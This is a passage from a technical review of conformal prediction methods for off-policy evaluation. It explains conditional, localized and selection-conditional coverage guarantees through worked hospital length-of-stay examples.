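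With α = 0.10, a score one day above the cutoff has a loss of 0.9, and a score one day below it has a loss of 0.1. Raising the cutoff slightly reduces the total loss by 0.9 per day for each score above it and adds 0.1 per day for each score below it. These changes balance when nine times as many scores lie below the cutoff as above it, so the best single cutoff is the 90th percentile.

Gibbs and colleagues replace θ with a function g(x), a weighted sum of d chosen features of the record, and choose the weights that minimize the total loss. Suppose g is the minimizer and f is any other function in the class. Adding a tiny amount ε of f to g cannot lower the total loss. For each episode, the change in the loss is

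- −ε(1−α)f(x_i) if the score is above g(x_i), which is a miss, and
- +εα f(x_i) if the score is below g(x_i), which means the interval contains the return.

The changes must add up to zero, since otherwise a small step along f or against it would reduce the loss. For a covered episode, α equals 1 − (1−α), and for a miss, −(1−α) equals 0 − (1−α). Both cases therefore fit one formula:

Σ f(x_i) × (1{s_i ≤ g(x_i)} − (1−α)) = 0 for every f in the class.

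Misses and successes therefore balance for every function in the class. For the function that marks patients over 80, this means 90 percent of their scores are at or below the cutoff.

So far this is true only of the episodes used in the fit, and a flexible g can fit them too closely. The method corrects for this by including the new episode. For each candidate return y, it computes the score, adds it to the n calibration scores and fits g to all n+1. The interval contains every candidate whose score is at most the fitted cutoff at the new patient's record. When y is the true return, the n+1 episodes are exchangeable and the fit treats them alike, so the expected error of the new episode equals the average over all n+1, which is zero.

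One detail remains. The fitted function usually passes exactly through up to d of the scores, and there the loss has a kink, so the derivative doesn't exist. The interval counts those scores as covered, which can only raise a group's coverage. For a list of K groups, Gibbs and colleagues obtain

1−α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1−α + K / ((n+1) P(G))

for every group G on the list, whether or not the groups overlap. The lower bound holds for every distribution, and the upper bound requires continuous scores. With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration episodes, coverage in a group with 5 percent of the patients is between 90 and 94 percent. With 1,000 episodes the upper bound exceeds 100 percent, so the interval could be much too wide. A randomized version brings coverage to exactly 90 percent in every group.

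The number of features, d, must be less than n+1, consistent with the impossibility results. Otherwise, the fitted function can pass through every score, so every candidate return is accepted and the interval covers the whole number line.

Gibbs and colleagues address changes in the mix of patients, but a new policy changes the stays of patients with a given record. Their argument extends to this case if the hospital multiplies each episode's loss, including the new one's, by its importance weight, which makes the weighted errors add up to zero. If the weights are exact, the new episode's expected error under the target policy is then also zero, by the same argument as in the method of Taufiq and colleagues, except that the kinks can cause too much coverage.

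### Multivalid prediction and later methods

Jung and colleagues, who first connected the derivative of the pinball loss with coverage, fit the same kind of regression to overlapping groups but leave out the new episode. They call their method multivalid. It needs only one fit, and its guarantee concerns the rule the hospital actually built: with high probability over the calibration data, coverage in every group is close to 90 percent. "Close" is loose, though. As Gibbs and colleagues report the bound, the deviation is of the order

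( (log(1/δ) + d log n) / (n P(G)²) )^(1/4),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For 20 groups, 10,000 episodes, a group with 5 percent of the patients and δ = 0.1, this is above 1 if one ignores the unknown constant, so it guarantees nothing. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, regression without the new episode covered too little when the number of features was 5 or 10 percent of the number of calibration episodes. Their own method stayed near the target, and its coverage varied little between calibration samples, although they prove no bound on that variation.

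Lee and Ren (2025) control a different quantity in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. They treat the miss rate as a function over a class of groups or neighborhoods and limit its overall size, mainly its root mean square, which gives large miss rates more weight than an average does. The pooled interval's miss rates of 2 percent among stable patients and 43 percent among unstable ones average 10 percent, but their root mean square is 19 percent. If the root mean square over patients is at most 10 percent, at most 4 percent of patients can have a miss rate of 50 percent or more, whereas an average of 10 percent allows 20 percent of patients. The guarantee holds at every sample size without assumptions on the distribution, but it no longer ensures 90 percent coverage for each group on the list.

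Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, keep the coverage target and let calibration change the shape of the prediction set. Gibbs and colleagues can only move the cutoff of a fixed score. This makes little difference for a single number such as length of stay, but for a set that has to contain several outcomes at once, calibration can turn or stretch it. The method searches for the set C that makes the following maximum as small as possible:

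max over f of E[ f(Z)(1{Y ∉ C(X)} − α) − f(Z)² ].

Z is the variable that defines the groups. If a(z) is the miss rate in group z minus α, the best choice of f is a(z)/2, and the maximum equals a quarter of the average of a(z)². The search therefore minimizes the mean squared coverage error across groups. Bao and colleagues prove that this error approaches the smallest possible for the chosen family of sets, but their method gives up the guarantee of at least 90 percent coverage.

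In their method, Z need not be part of x. The hospital can use genetic risk from its research data during calibration, even if it doesn't know a patient's risk at admission. However, intervals can be much longer when the groups are hidden. If nothing in the record distinguishes stable from unstable patients, 90 percent coverage of the unstable ones requires a half-width of 4.93 days for everybody. The average length is then 9.87 days, more than twice as long as with known groups.

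Extra information can also make the cutoff depend less on which episodes happen to be in the calibration sample. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the analyst knows certain averages from another source. For example, a hospital may know from its admission records that 20 percent of patients are unstable, while its calibration sample happens to contain 15 percent. The method reweights the calibration episodes to match the known share, then uses those weights to compute the cutoff or the quantile regression. For the pooled interval in the running example, the paper's formula implies that knowing the share of unstable patients reduces the variance of coverage across large calibration samples by 30 percent.

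Knowing the share helps because coverage differs between the two groups. Once each group has its own cutoff, knowing the share no longer reduces the variance of overall coverage. In eight simulated settings, Wang and colleagues found that knowing a few averages of the record reduced the variance by 16 percent on average, and knowing the mean score reduced it by 61 percent. The ranking argument no longer holds after reweighting, so for quantile regression their bound on the coverage error shrinks only like 1/√n, whereas the bound of Gibbs and colleagues shrinks like 1/n.

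### Where a list of groups falls short

The analyst has to choose the groups without looking at the calibration scores. If the hospital searches these scores for patients with large errors and then calibrates them as a group on the same scores, it loses the guarantee, just as it would if it used the calibration data to choose between models. The hospital can search the part of the logs used to fit the model without losing the guarantee, but a group found there may just reflect chance.

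Group membership must also be known when the episode starts. Calibrating by treatment, for example, does not work directly if the target policy picks treatments at random. To get around this in a simulation with four actions, Taufiq and colleagues built an interval for each action and took the union of all four. Coverage was 96 percent instead of 90, and at the largest change of policy the average length was 11.4, compared with 10.0 for the weighted method. The union does not depend on how likely the target policy is to choose each action, so even an action the policy almost never takes can widen the interval.

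Grouping episodes by combinations of traits quickly leaves too few in each group. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 calibration episodes give an average of fewer than ten per combination. If all combinations were equally common, more than a third would have fewer than nine episodes and therefore an infinite 90 percent interval. Lee and Ren draw the same conclusion about fine partitions with small or moderate samples.

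Quantile regression over the ten traits avoids this because it needs only ten or so features, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for combinations of traits. Suppose patients are split equally into four groups: stable young, stable old, unstable young and unstable old. Coverage could be 100 percent for the stable young and the unstable old, and 80 percent for the other two groups. It would still be exactly 90 percent for each of the stable, the unstable, the young and the old. Adding a feature for "unstable and old" would fix this example, but would require estimating one more coefficient.

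Coverage within each named group is still an average over that group, so a 90 percent interval for unstable patients can miss every patient in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of them. If the same happens among stable patients, a tenth of all patients have no coverage, as can happen with a pooled interval. Calibrating separately for named groups prevents misses from being concentrated in those groups, but it doesn't reduce the total number of patients whom the interval may always miss.

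### When people act on the sets

Equal coverage is often treated as the definition of a fair prediction set. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people use such sets to make decisions. Their 600 participants did one of three classification tasks, which were recognizing a person's occupation from a photo shown for one second, occupation from a short biography, or emotion from a voice recording. In each task, a quarter of the participants worked without help. The others saw prediction sets with a 90 percent target, calibrated either with one cutoff for everyone, separately by group, or with a method that fixes the sets' average size. The groups were age brackets in the photo task and men and women in the other two.

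For each group, Cresswell and colleagues estimated how much the sets improved the odds of a correct answer, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Calibration | Largest gap in coverage | Largest gap in average set size | Ratio of improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | One cutoff | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photos | By group | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
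| Biographies | One cutoff | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | By group | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices | One cutoff | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices | By group | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate calibration reduced the gap in coverage but made the benefits less equal. In the photo task, the odds of a correct answer for older people were 9 percent lower with group-calibrated sets than with no help, though this difference was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this pattern to set size. To reach 90 percent coverage in a group that is hard for the model, the sets have to include more options, and a longer list helps a person less. They recommend aiming for equal set sizes, or for sets that contain a single answer equally often in every group.

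The evidence that separate calibration made the benefits less equal is consistent but not conclusive, because the ratios are descriptive and some of the underlying improvements were not significant. The set-size explanation also fits one result badly, since equal set sizes evidently don't ensure equal benefits. In the biography task, the method that fixes the average size produced sets that differed by only 0.01 options on average between men and women, yet its ratio was 1.34, as high as with separate calibration.

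The recommendation is also hard to apply to return intervals, which the experiments did not include. In the running example, giving stable and unstable patients intervals of equal length means returning to the pooled half-width of 2.37 days, with 57 percent coverage for unstable patients. That might be tolerable if a doctor uses the interval as one hint among several and would ignore a range of ten days. It is dangerous if the hospital reserves beds or triggers a warning based on the interval's upper end, because a miss then does harm directly, without a person choosing from a list.

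A better model for the hard-to-predict group helps in both situations. If an additional test at admission reduced the standard deviation of the errors for unstable patients from 3 days to 2, the half-width they need for 90 percent coverage would fall from 4.93 to 3.29 days.

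## Calibrating near the initial state and modeling returns state by state

Separate calibration for patients over 80 leaves out the errors for patients aged 79 and treats everyone from 81 to 100 alike. Localized calibration avoids such cutoffs by giving more weight to calibration episodes that began in a state similar to the new patient's, so an unstable patient's interval depends mainly on the errors for other unstable patients. Another approach relies on the model to estimate how widely returns vary from each initial state.

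### Closeness weights and the ranking argument

A kernel K turns distance into a weight that is largest at distance zero and falls at a rate set by a bandwidth h. In the interval for a new patient with record x, a calibration episode with record x_i gets the weight K((x_i − x)/h). The cutoff is the weighted 90 percent quantile of the scores, with the new episode's share of the weight placed at infinity, as in the method for a changed policy. The simplest kernel is a window, which gives weight 1 to every episode within a set distance and 0 to the rest.

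This recipe can fail to provide even the marginal guarantee. Suppose 109 of 110 patients are in the log and the other is new, with each equally likely to be the new one. Ten are 50 years old, 90 are 60 and ten are 70. The model's errors for the 60-year-olds are all smaller than its errors for the others, and the window includes patients up to 12 years younger or older. A new patient aged 50 then has 99 logged neighbors, 90 of them aged 60. The cutoff is the 90th smallest of the neighbors' errors, which is the largest error among the 60-year-olds. The new patient's error is larger, so the interval misses their return. The same happens for a new patient aged 70. The method therefore misses with probability 20/110, or about 18 percent, when the guarantee allows at most 10 percent.

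The weighted guarantee requires the same weight function whichever episode is the new one, but here the window moves with the new patient. As a result, the 60-year-olds lower the cutoff for both of the other groups.

A method that Leying Guan published in 2023 restores marginal coverage with an extra calibration step, as Delbianco and Tohmé explain in *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026). It adjusts the nominal level until at least 90 percent of the n+1 episodes would fall within their own local cutoffs if each were treated as the new one. In the example, a level of 94 percent covers 98 of the 110 patients, which is too few, and 95 percent covers 100. The ten patients missed at 95 percent are all aged 50 or 70, so coverage among the 20 patients of those ages is only 50 percent.

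### A random center

Rohan Hore and Rina Barber's randomly localized conformal prediction (2025) needs no adjustment of the level. It draws a center c near the new patient's record, using the kernel as the probability distribution, then weights all episodes, including the new one, by their closeness to c.

Because the kernel is symmetric, a patient at v is as likely to produce a center at c as a patient at c is to produce a center at v. By Bayes' rule, once c is known, the new patient's record follows the distribution of all patients reweighted by K((v − c)/h). Knowing c also fixes the weight function, so the ordinary theorem for weighted episodes applies. Coverage is therefore at least 90 percent for each possible center, and also on average over centers.

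In the example, a 50-year-old's center is equally likely to fall anywhere between 38 and 62. If the center is below 48, the window contains only the ten 50-year-olds, and coverage is 90 percent. If it is between 48 and 58, the window also contains the 60-year-olds, and the interval always misses. If it is above 58, the window contains all 110 patients, and coverage among the 50- and 70-year-olds together is 45 percent. Averaged over the centers, coverage is 45 percent for the 50- and 70-year-olds and 100 percent for the 60-year-olds, which gives exactly 90 percent overall.

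The guarantee covers a patient picked at random from a neighborhood, with closer patients more likely to be picked. It doesn't cover any particular patient, including the one at the center. If the center is age 55, the interval contains the return for 90 of the 100 patients in the window, and all ten misses are 50-year-olds. Because the method is randomized, two patients with identical records can get different intervals.

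### From the neighborhood to the patient

Delbianco and Tohmé fix the center at the patient of interest, x, and prove that coverage there is at least 1 − α − ε. The localization error ε measures how much the neighbors' score distributions differ from the patient's. It is the average of the largest gap between each neighbor's cumulative distribution function and the patient's, with closer neighbors weighted more heavily.

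The proof relies on the kernel being largest at the center. This makes the center's cutoff at least as large as any neighbor's, and an interval with that cutoff covers at least 90 percent of the neighborhood. Replacing the neighbors' score distributions with the patient's own then changes coverage by at most ε.

Suppose half of an unstable patient's neighborhood consists of stable patients. The standard deviations are still 1 day for stable patients and 3 days for unstable ones. The gap between the two score distributions is at most 48 percentage points, so ε is 24 points, and the theorem guarantees the unstable patient 66 percent coverage. With many episodes, the half-width would be about 3.84 days, which would give the patient 80 percent coverage. A hospital can't compute ε, because it doesn't know the score distributions.

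To turn ε into a rate, one has to assume smoothness. Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, do this for the random-center method. For any score cutoff t and any two records u and u′, they assume

|F(t | u) − F(t | u′)| ≤ L‖u − u′‖^β,

where F(t | u) is the probability that the score is at most t for a patient with record u. With β = 1, the score distribution may change at most in proportion to the distance between records. They also assume that patients are not too rare anywhere in the region of possible records (the density is at least p_min), that the region has no thin spikes, and that no single score value has positive probability.

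Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, coverage differs from 1 − α by at most a constant times

h^β + √( log(4/δ) / (n p_min h^d) ) + log(4/δ) / (n p_min h^d)

for every patient within distance h of the center. Here n is the number of calibration episodes and d is the number of measurements in the record. The first term is the error from using neighbors who differ from the patient, and the other two come from having few of them. An earlier bound by Min and colleagues averages over calibration samples and random centers, while this one holds for the interval rule actually built.

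Under the constants in the appendix, with α = δ = 0.10 and a kernel that weights every episode in the window equally, the theorem applies only if the expected number of calibration episodes in the window is at least about 580,000. Even then, the terms for sampling error add up to 5 percentage points. These terms are very pessimistic, since by the Beta law the coverage of an ordinary cutoff from 580,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 0.04 points.

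With the best bandwidth, the coverage error shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of episodes, β the smoothness and d the number of measurements. For β = 1, halving the error takes eight times as many episodes with one measurement and 1,024 times as many with eight. Conrad and colleagues simulated the one-measurement case at three degrees of smoothness, and the coverage error fell with exponents of 0.29, 0.32 and 0.33, compared with the predicted 0.25, 0.30 and 0.33.

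### How quickly the neighbors run out

Suppose a record has d measurements, each scaled between 0 and 1, and 10,000 calibration episodes are spread evenly over the resulting cube. The table shows how many fall into a cube-shaped window around a patient at the center of the cube.

| Measurements | Window 0.5 wide | Window 0.4 wide | Width needed for 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.10 |
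| 2 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 625 | 256 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 39 | 7 | 0.75 |

With eight measurements, a window half as wide as the cube contains about 39 episodes for a patient in the middle, and one 0.4 wide contains fewer than the nine needed for a finite 90 percent interval. The wider window is hardly local, yet coverage within it still has a standard deviation of almost 5 percentage points. Patients away from the middle have fewer neighbors because part of their window lies outside the cube. With the wider window, the average over all patients is about 13 episodes, and a patient in a corner can expect 0.15.

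One remedy is to measure closeness on fewer variables. He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, calibrate forecasts from a single time series with kernel weights. They suggest basing the weights on a few important variables chosen beforehand, while keeping all variables in the prediction model. They do this for wind power and bicycle rentals, and report coverage closer to the target in separate regions, with intervals of competitive width. With two variables, the window that held seven episodes holds 1,600. But their coverage results then condition only on those two variables, and patients with the same values for both may differ in everything else.

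After a policy change, each episode's closeness weight must be multiplied by its importance weight. If the weights of the 39 episodes average 1, a candidate return with a weight above 39/9, or about 4.3, always enters the interval, however badly it fits the model. In the earlier example with ten treatment decisions, the raw products of action ratios reduced 1,000 episodes to the equivalent of 12 equally weighted ones. By the same calculation, 39 episodes would be equivalent to less than one.

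### Localized intervals for treatment effects

Delbianco and Tohmé test localization on individual treatment effects, the difference between a patient's outcome with a treatment and without it. Nobody observes both outcomes. They calibrate an interval for each outcome on the patients who actually had it, which is valid if doctors chose treatments only on the basis of recorded information. For a new patient, two 95 percent intervals combine into a 90 percent interval for the difference. (For a policy that always gives a particular patient the same treatment, one of the two intervals would be enough.)

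Their simulation has 4,000 patients, half of them used for calibration, and 20 patient variables, of which only three matter. The kernel gives more weight to variables that seem to influence the treatment effect. To look for gaps in coverage, they split the patients into tenths by each of five quantities and report the lowest coverage among the 50 slices, against a target of 90 percent.

| Bandwidth | Coverage overall | Coverage in the worst slice | Infinite intervals |
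|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 99.4% | 98.1% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 99.1% | 97.6% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 98.6% | 92.7% | 0% |
| No localization | 98.1% | 86.9% | 0% |

Localization raises coverage in the worst slice, but the table makes it look more effective than it is. Combining two 95 percent intervals makes coverage too high throughout, and an infinite interval always counts as a success. The results are weaker for patients with one known outcome, who need only a single interval. Without localization, their coverage was 85.3 percent overall and 35.3 percent in the worst slice. With it, coverage was 88.7 percent overall and 71.4 percent in the worst slice, at almost the same average length, and fewer than 1 percent of the intervals were infinite. Delbianco and Tohmé attribute the remaining shortfall to the localization error. In their simulation,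 the spread of the effect jumps at a certain value of one variable, and the bandwidth was too wide to separate the two sides.

The choice of variables mattered more than the localization itself. A kernel that treated all 20 variables alike gave 35.3 percent in the worst slice, the same as no localization, because in 20 dimensions all patients are about equally far apart. On a benchmark with only about 70 treated patients for calibration, the bandwidth rule produced neighborhoods so wide that the results were close to those of ordinary calibration. That rule must use only the training data, because the theorem would not apply if the bandwidth were chosen on the calibration episodes.

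### CP-Gen and the expected return from a state

In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) propose CP-Gen, a method for episodes with many decisions. Its interval is meant to cover V(s), the expected return of the target policy from an initial state s, rather than the return of one episode. The method fits a model that generates synthetic episodes, pairs each logged calibration episode with synthetic ones from the same initial state, and records the differences in return. It then calibrates an interval for this difference and adds the model's average return from s under the target policy to both endpoints.

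The importance weight of a pair depends on its initial state and its difference in return. With continuous states, no two pairs match on both, so CP-Gen averages the products of action ratios over pairs with similar values. It uses nearby states only for this averaging. The calibration step still uses pairs from all initial states without weighting them by closeness, so CP-Gen is not a localized method in the sense above. The logged and synthetic episodes both follow the behavior policy, which doubles the number of ratios in each product. If the two sets of actions are independent, the mean square in the ten-decision example rises from 87 to about 7,500 before averaging.

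The theorem guarantees that, for a random initial state, the interval contains the difference between one real and one synthetic return with probability at least 1 − α minus a weight error. This guarantee is marginal, so it doesn't establish coverage for the patient in state s. It also doesn't imply that the interval contains V(s). For example, if the difference is 0 in 97 percent of pairs and 30 days in the rest, an interval containing only 0 has 97 percent coverage but misses the average difference of 0.9 days. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that α has to suit the distribution of rewards.

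The interval can also be far too wide for an expected value. If real and synthetic stays each have a standard deviation of 3 days, their difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 days, and a 95 percent interval extends 8.3 days in each direction. The interval remains this wide even with unlimited data and a perfect model, when the expected stay is known exactly.

The experiments produced one 95 percent interval in each of four settings: an inventory problem, a sepsis simulator, a simulated running robot, and hospital records of patients who received potassium. All four intervals contained the true value. This is weak evidence for 95 percent coverage, because a method with 80 percent coverage would have a 41 percent chance of capturing the true value all four times. In the inventory problem, the interval was 322 to 4,825 and the true value was 2,849. On a version of this problem with discrete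 states, the method of Foffano and colleagues gave intervals about 26 percent wider.

### Quantile-based scores

Conformalized quantile regression leaves the adaptation to the model. The model estimates a low and a high quantile of the return for each record, say the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the score is

s(x,y) = max{ q̂_lo(x) − y, y − q̂_hi(x) },

the distance by which the return lies outside the two estimates (negative if it lies between them). Calibration then moves both ends outward or inward by the same amount for everybody.

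If the estimated quantiles were exact, every initial state would have 90 percent coverage without any correction. Conrad and colleagues call a score pivotal if, as here, one cutoff is right for all states. When a score is exactly pivotal, localization only reduces the number of usable episodes. Localization is useful when the quantile estimates are poor.

Calibration doesn't identify where the estimates are wrong. Suppose the model is exact for stable patients, with a half-width of 1.645 days, but gives unstable patients 2.93 days instead of the correct 4.93. Calibration then widens all intervals by about 0.28 days on each side. Coverage is 90 percent on average, but 95 percent for stable patients and 72 percent for unstable ones. The 72 percent is better than the 57 percent unstable patients had with a constant width, but the improvement depends entirely on the model.

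For such scores, Conrad and colleagues replace the term h^β in their bound with the error of the estimated quantiles, and this error must be small in every state. The error of standard local quantile estimators shrinks like m^(−β/(2β+d)) with m training episodes, again ignoring logarithms. Localized calibration has the same rate, so with eight measurements a flexible model also needs about a thousand times the data to halve its error. A model does better only if its built-in assumptions, such as dependence on a few variables, are true.

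### Quantiles under a policy nobody has followed

Taufiq and colleagues combine this score with importance weights. Their conditional result, Proposition 4.3, is that under three assumptions, for every t > 0, the share of patients whose coverage is below 1 − α − t tends to zero in probability as the training and calibration data grow without limit.

1. The average error of the estimated importance weights tends to zero. This is hard to achieve if the new rule often gives a treatment that doctors rarely gave, because the logs then say little about its returns.
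2. Near the two true quantiles, the density of returns under the target policy lies between fixed positive limits, for all patients. A policy that mixes treatments can violate this. If a rule gives 5 percent of similar patients a drug that triples their stay, the 95th percentile lies in the gap between short and long stays, where there are hardly any returns. The logs may have no such gap at that percentile, because the doctors used another mix.
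3. The errors of the two estimated quantiles tend to zero on average over patients (more precisely, some positive power of the larger error does). These must be quantiles under the target policy.

The third assumption is hard to meet because fitting quantiles to the logs in the usual way gives the quantiles under the behavior policy. To get those under the target policy, one can multiply each episode's pinball loss by its importance weight, but this needs accurate weights. Bad weights therefore undermine the third assumption as well as the first. For this reason, the result is not doubly robust, as a related theorem by Lei and Candès is for treatment effects. (Doubly robust means that the conclusion holds if either of two estimates is good.)

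Taufiq and colleagues' four-action simulation doesn't test the proposition. It fits the quantiles under the behavior policy, so the third assumption fails whenever the target policy differs from that policy, and it reports only average coverage. The importance weights keep that average at 90 percent, but they can't correct how the intervals vary from one context to another. For example, if a new rule makes stays more variable only for unstable patients, the uncalibrated interval is too narrow for them, and calibration widens the intervals for all patients.

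Wan and colleagues' rejection sampling makes the third assumption easier to satisfy, because ordinary quantile regression on the retained episodes estimates the quantiles under the target policy. But their conditional result still requires those estimates to converge, and rejection leaves fewer episodes for training.

### Where the fit has to be accurate

An error in an estimated quantile costs more coverage where returns vary less. If both ends of the interval are 0.3 days too close to the center, coverage drops by about 8 points for stable patients and 2 for unstable ones. Chen and Li (2026), in *Colorful Pinball*, use this to improve the fit. They estimate a quantile of the score for each record. If f(x) is the density of the score at its true quantile and e(x) is the estimation error, then for small errors

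squared coverage error ≈ f(x)² e(x)², and excess pinball loss ≈ ½ f(x) e(x)².

The pinball loss thus has one fewer factor of f(x) than the squared coverage error. Multiplying each episode's loss by f(x) makes the two proportional, so minimizing the weighted loss also minimizes the average squared coverage error. Since f(x) is unknown, Chen and Li estimate three nearby quantiles of the score and compute the density from the distances between them. They refit the middle quantile with the weighted loss on a second part of the calibration data. On a third part, they apply the ordinary conformal correction, which preserves the marginal guarantee.

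Density weighting may not help the patients a hospital worries about. With the ordinary pinball loss, a one-point coverage error among unstable patients adds three times as much to the loss as the same error among stable ones, because f(x) is a third as large for unstable patients. Weighting by density removes this difference, so when a model isn't flexible enough to fit both groups, unstable patients have relatively less influence on the fit than they would under the ordinary loss. The method also assumes that logged and new episodes follow the same distribution, so it would need importance weights after a change of policy.

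### Returns without a fixed end

The method of Gan and colleagues for endless processes also depends on a return model, which supplies everything after the first k observed rewards. Besides the average weight error, its coverage guarantee therefore loses a term for the model's error,

√( 2 L γ^k E[ sup_s W₁(η(s), η̂(s)) ] ).

Here L is an upper limit on the density of returns, and γ is the discount factor. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the true return distribution η(s) and the model's η̂(s), which is how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The supremum is this distance at the state where the model is worst.

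Suppose returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, so that L is 0.133. If the model is off by 1 in its worst state and γ is 0.8, the term is 46 points for k = 1 and 30 points for k = 5. It does not drop below 5 points until k = 21, when the squared product of action ratios in the two-drug example averages about 12,000.

The theorem bounds only average coverage, even though the term depends on the worst state. A perfect return model makes the term zero, but using absolute error as the score could still result in 98 percent coverage for stable patients and 57 percent for unstable ones.

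Gan and colleagues tested the method with k from 1 to 5 on a two-state process, a process whose state is two continuous numbers, and Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car has to get up a hill. Average coverage was close to 90 percent in all three. Intervals taken directly from the learned return distribution covered less than 90 percent of returns in the first two problems, so calibration corrected the model's errors on average. The policy changes were small, however. In the two-state problem, no action ratio exceeded 1.5, so the product over five steps was at most 7.6. Intervals became longer as k grew.

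### Why a limit gives no number

The conditional results of Taufiq and colleagues and of Wan and colleagues hold in the limit of infinite data, whether the quantile error shrinks quickly or slowly. Errors of 10/√m days and 10/m^0.1 days both tend to zero as the number of training episodes m grows. With 10,000 episodes, however, the first is 0.1 days and the second is 4 days, almost the entire half-width that unstable patients need. The slower rate applies when the quantile depends smoothly on eight measurements.

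The amount of data needed also depends on the unknown distribution, and no amount is enough for every distribution. Suppose half of the patients are unstable, and patients alternate between stable and unstable with tiny changes in a laboratory value. This dependence can be smooth and satisfy every assumption, but a model fitted to too few episodes captures only the mixture and gives everyone a half-width of 3.84 days, so coverage for the unstable half is 80 percent. With enough episodes, the model would capture the pattern and coverage would approach 90 percent, but for any given log there is a finer pattern that the model would still miss.

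## What happens when the interval decides which episodes run

A hospital can use an upper bound on cost as a safety gate for a new dosing rule. It computes the bound U(x) for each arriving patient and uses the new rule if U(x) is at most 30 days. Otherwise it falls back on the doctors' present practice. The 90 percent guarantee is an average over all arriving patients, and those who get the new rule are not a random sample of them.

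### Breaches among all patients and among those accepted

Suppose U(x) is a valid 90 percent upper bound for stays under the new rule. If an accepted patient breaches the limit ℓ, the stay is longer than ℓ, and ℓ is at least U(x). The stay therefore exceeds its bound, so every breach among accepted patients is also a miss. This gives

P(run and Y > ℓ) ≤ P(Y > U(X)) ≤ α.

Of 1,000 arriving patients, the hospital should expect at most 100 to receive the new rule and breach the limit. Dividing by the share accepted gives the breach rate among the patients who receive the rule:

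P(Y > ℓ | run) ≤ α / P(run).

The earlier bound α/p also applies to the patients the gate accepts. If the gate accepts 20 percent of patients, up to half of those accepted may have returns outside their intervals. If it accepts 10 percent or fewer, all of them may.

The worst case can arise with an ordinary conformal bound. Suppose the model predicts short stays for 200 of 1,000 patients, but half of these have an undetected second infection and stay for 35 days. If those 100 patients have the largest prediction errors, the cutoff falls just below their errors. The bound then holds for the other 900 patients, so coverage is 90 percent, but half of the 200 accepted patients stay longer than their bound.

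Both inequalities hold on average over calibration samples. For the one gate the hospital has built, α in the inequalities must be replaced by that gate's actual miss rate. With 99 calibration episodes, the miss rate exceeds 15 percent for about 6 percent of samples. If such a gate accepts a fifth of patients, more than 75 percent of those accepted could breach.

Neither inequality covers patients on the fallback. The gate sends the patients with the longest predicted stays to the fallback, so patients on it may exceed the limit more often than they did when doctors used it for everyone.

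### Why accepted patients have too many misses

A patient can pass the gate because the stay will be short or because the prediction is too low. Suppose expected stays under the new rule vary between patients with a mean of 27.8 days and a standard deviation of 4 days. The model predicts each patient's expected stay with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 3 days, and actual stays vary around the expected stay with a standard deviation of 4 days. If all three are normally distributed, the difference between stay and prediction has a standard deviation of 5 days, and the 90 percent upper bound is the prediction plus 6.4 days.

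The gate then accepts the fifth of patients whose predicted stay is at most 23.6 days. Their predictions are on average 2.5 days too low, and 20 percent of their stays exceed the upper bound, twice the nominal rate. About 9 percent exceed the 30-day limit, compared with 35 percent if the hospital applied the rule to everyone. So the gate helps a lot here, but the 9 percent figure depends on the assumed distributions, and the conformal guarantee alone would allow up to 50 percent.

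Lowering α improves the guarantee slowly, because it also raises the bound, so the gate accepts fewer patients. At α = 0.02, the gate accepts only 5 percent of patients, and the limit on their breach rate falls from 50 to 38 percent.

Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage among cases an analyst singles out can be far below the nominal rate. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, tested nearly the same gate on records of intensive-care patients. They calibrated on 3,000 patients, then selected, from 2,000 others, those whose interval for length of stay ended below 6 days. At high nominal coverage, the ordinary intervals missed the selected patients' true length of stay more often than the nominal rate allows. Jin and Ren also cite a drug-discovery data set in which more than 30 percent of the prediction sets that looked promising were wrong, at a nominal miss rate of 1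 percent.

### Coverage for the patients who pass

Jin and Ren restore coverage with a method called JOMI. Its inputs are a fitted model, calibration episodes, and a selection rule that doesn't depend on the order of those episodes. For each calibration patient, the method swaps that patient with the new one and applies the selection rule again. It keeps the calibration patient only if the rule would still select whoever is in the new patient's place. The cutoff then comes from the scores of the patients it has kept. (The swap has to include a candidate return for the new patient, because the gate's own cutoff may depend on it.)

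If the hospital built the gate from separate data, the method keeps only the calibration patients who would have passed it. This is the same as calibrating separately for a named group, in this case the accepted patients.

JOMI guarantees at least 90 percent coverage given that the gate accepts the patient, but this probability is an average over calibration data and accepted patients. In the intensive-care experiment, coverage among accepted patients matched the target. The theorem requires old and new episodes to be exchangeable. After a policy change, Wan and colleagues' rejection sampling could supply episodes that meet this requirement if each involves a single decision and the behavior policy is known.

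A corrected interval doesn't determine who should receive the new rule. In the example above, the margin for accepted patients would grow from 6.4 to 8.6 days, so those with predictions above 21.4 days would have upper bounds beyond the limit. If the hospital then rejected them, it would be selecting patients a second time, and the corrected 90 percent guarantee would no longer apply to those who remain.

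### Calibrating the breach rate

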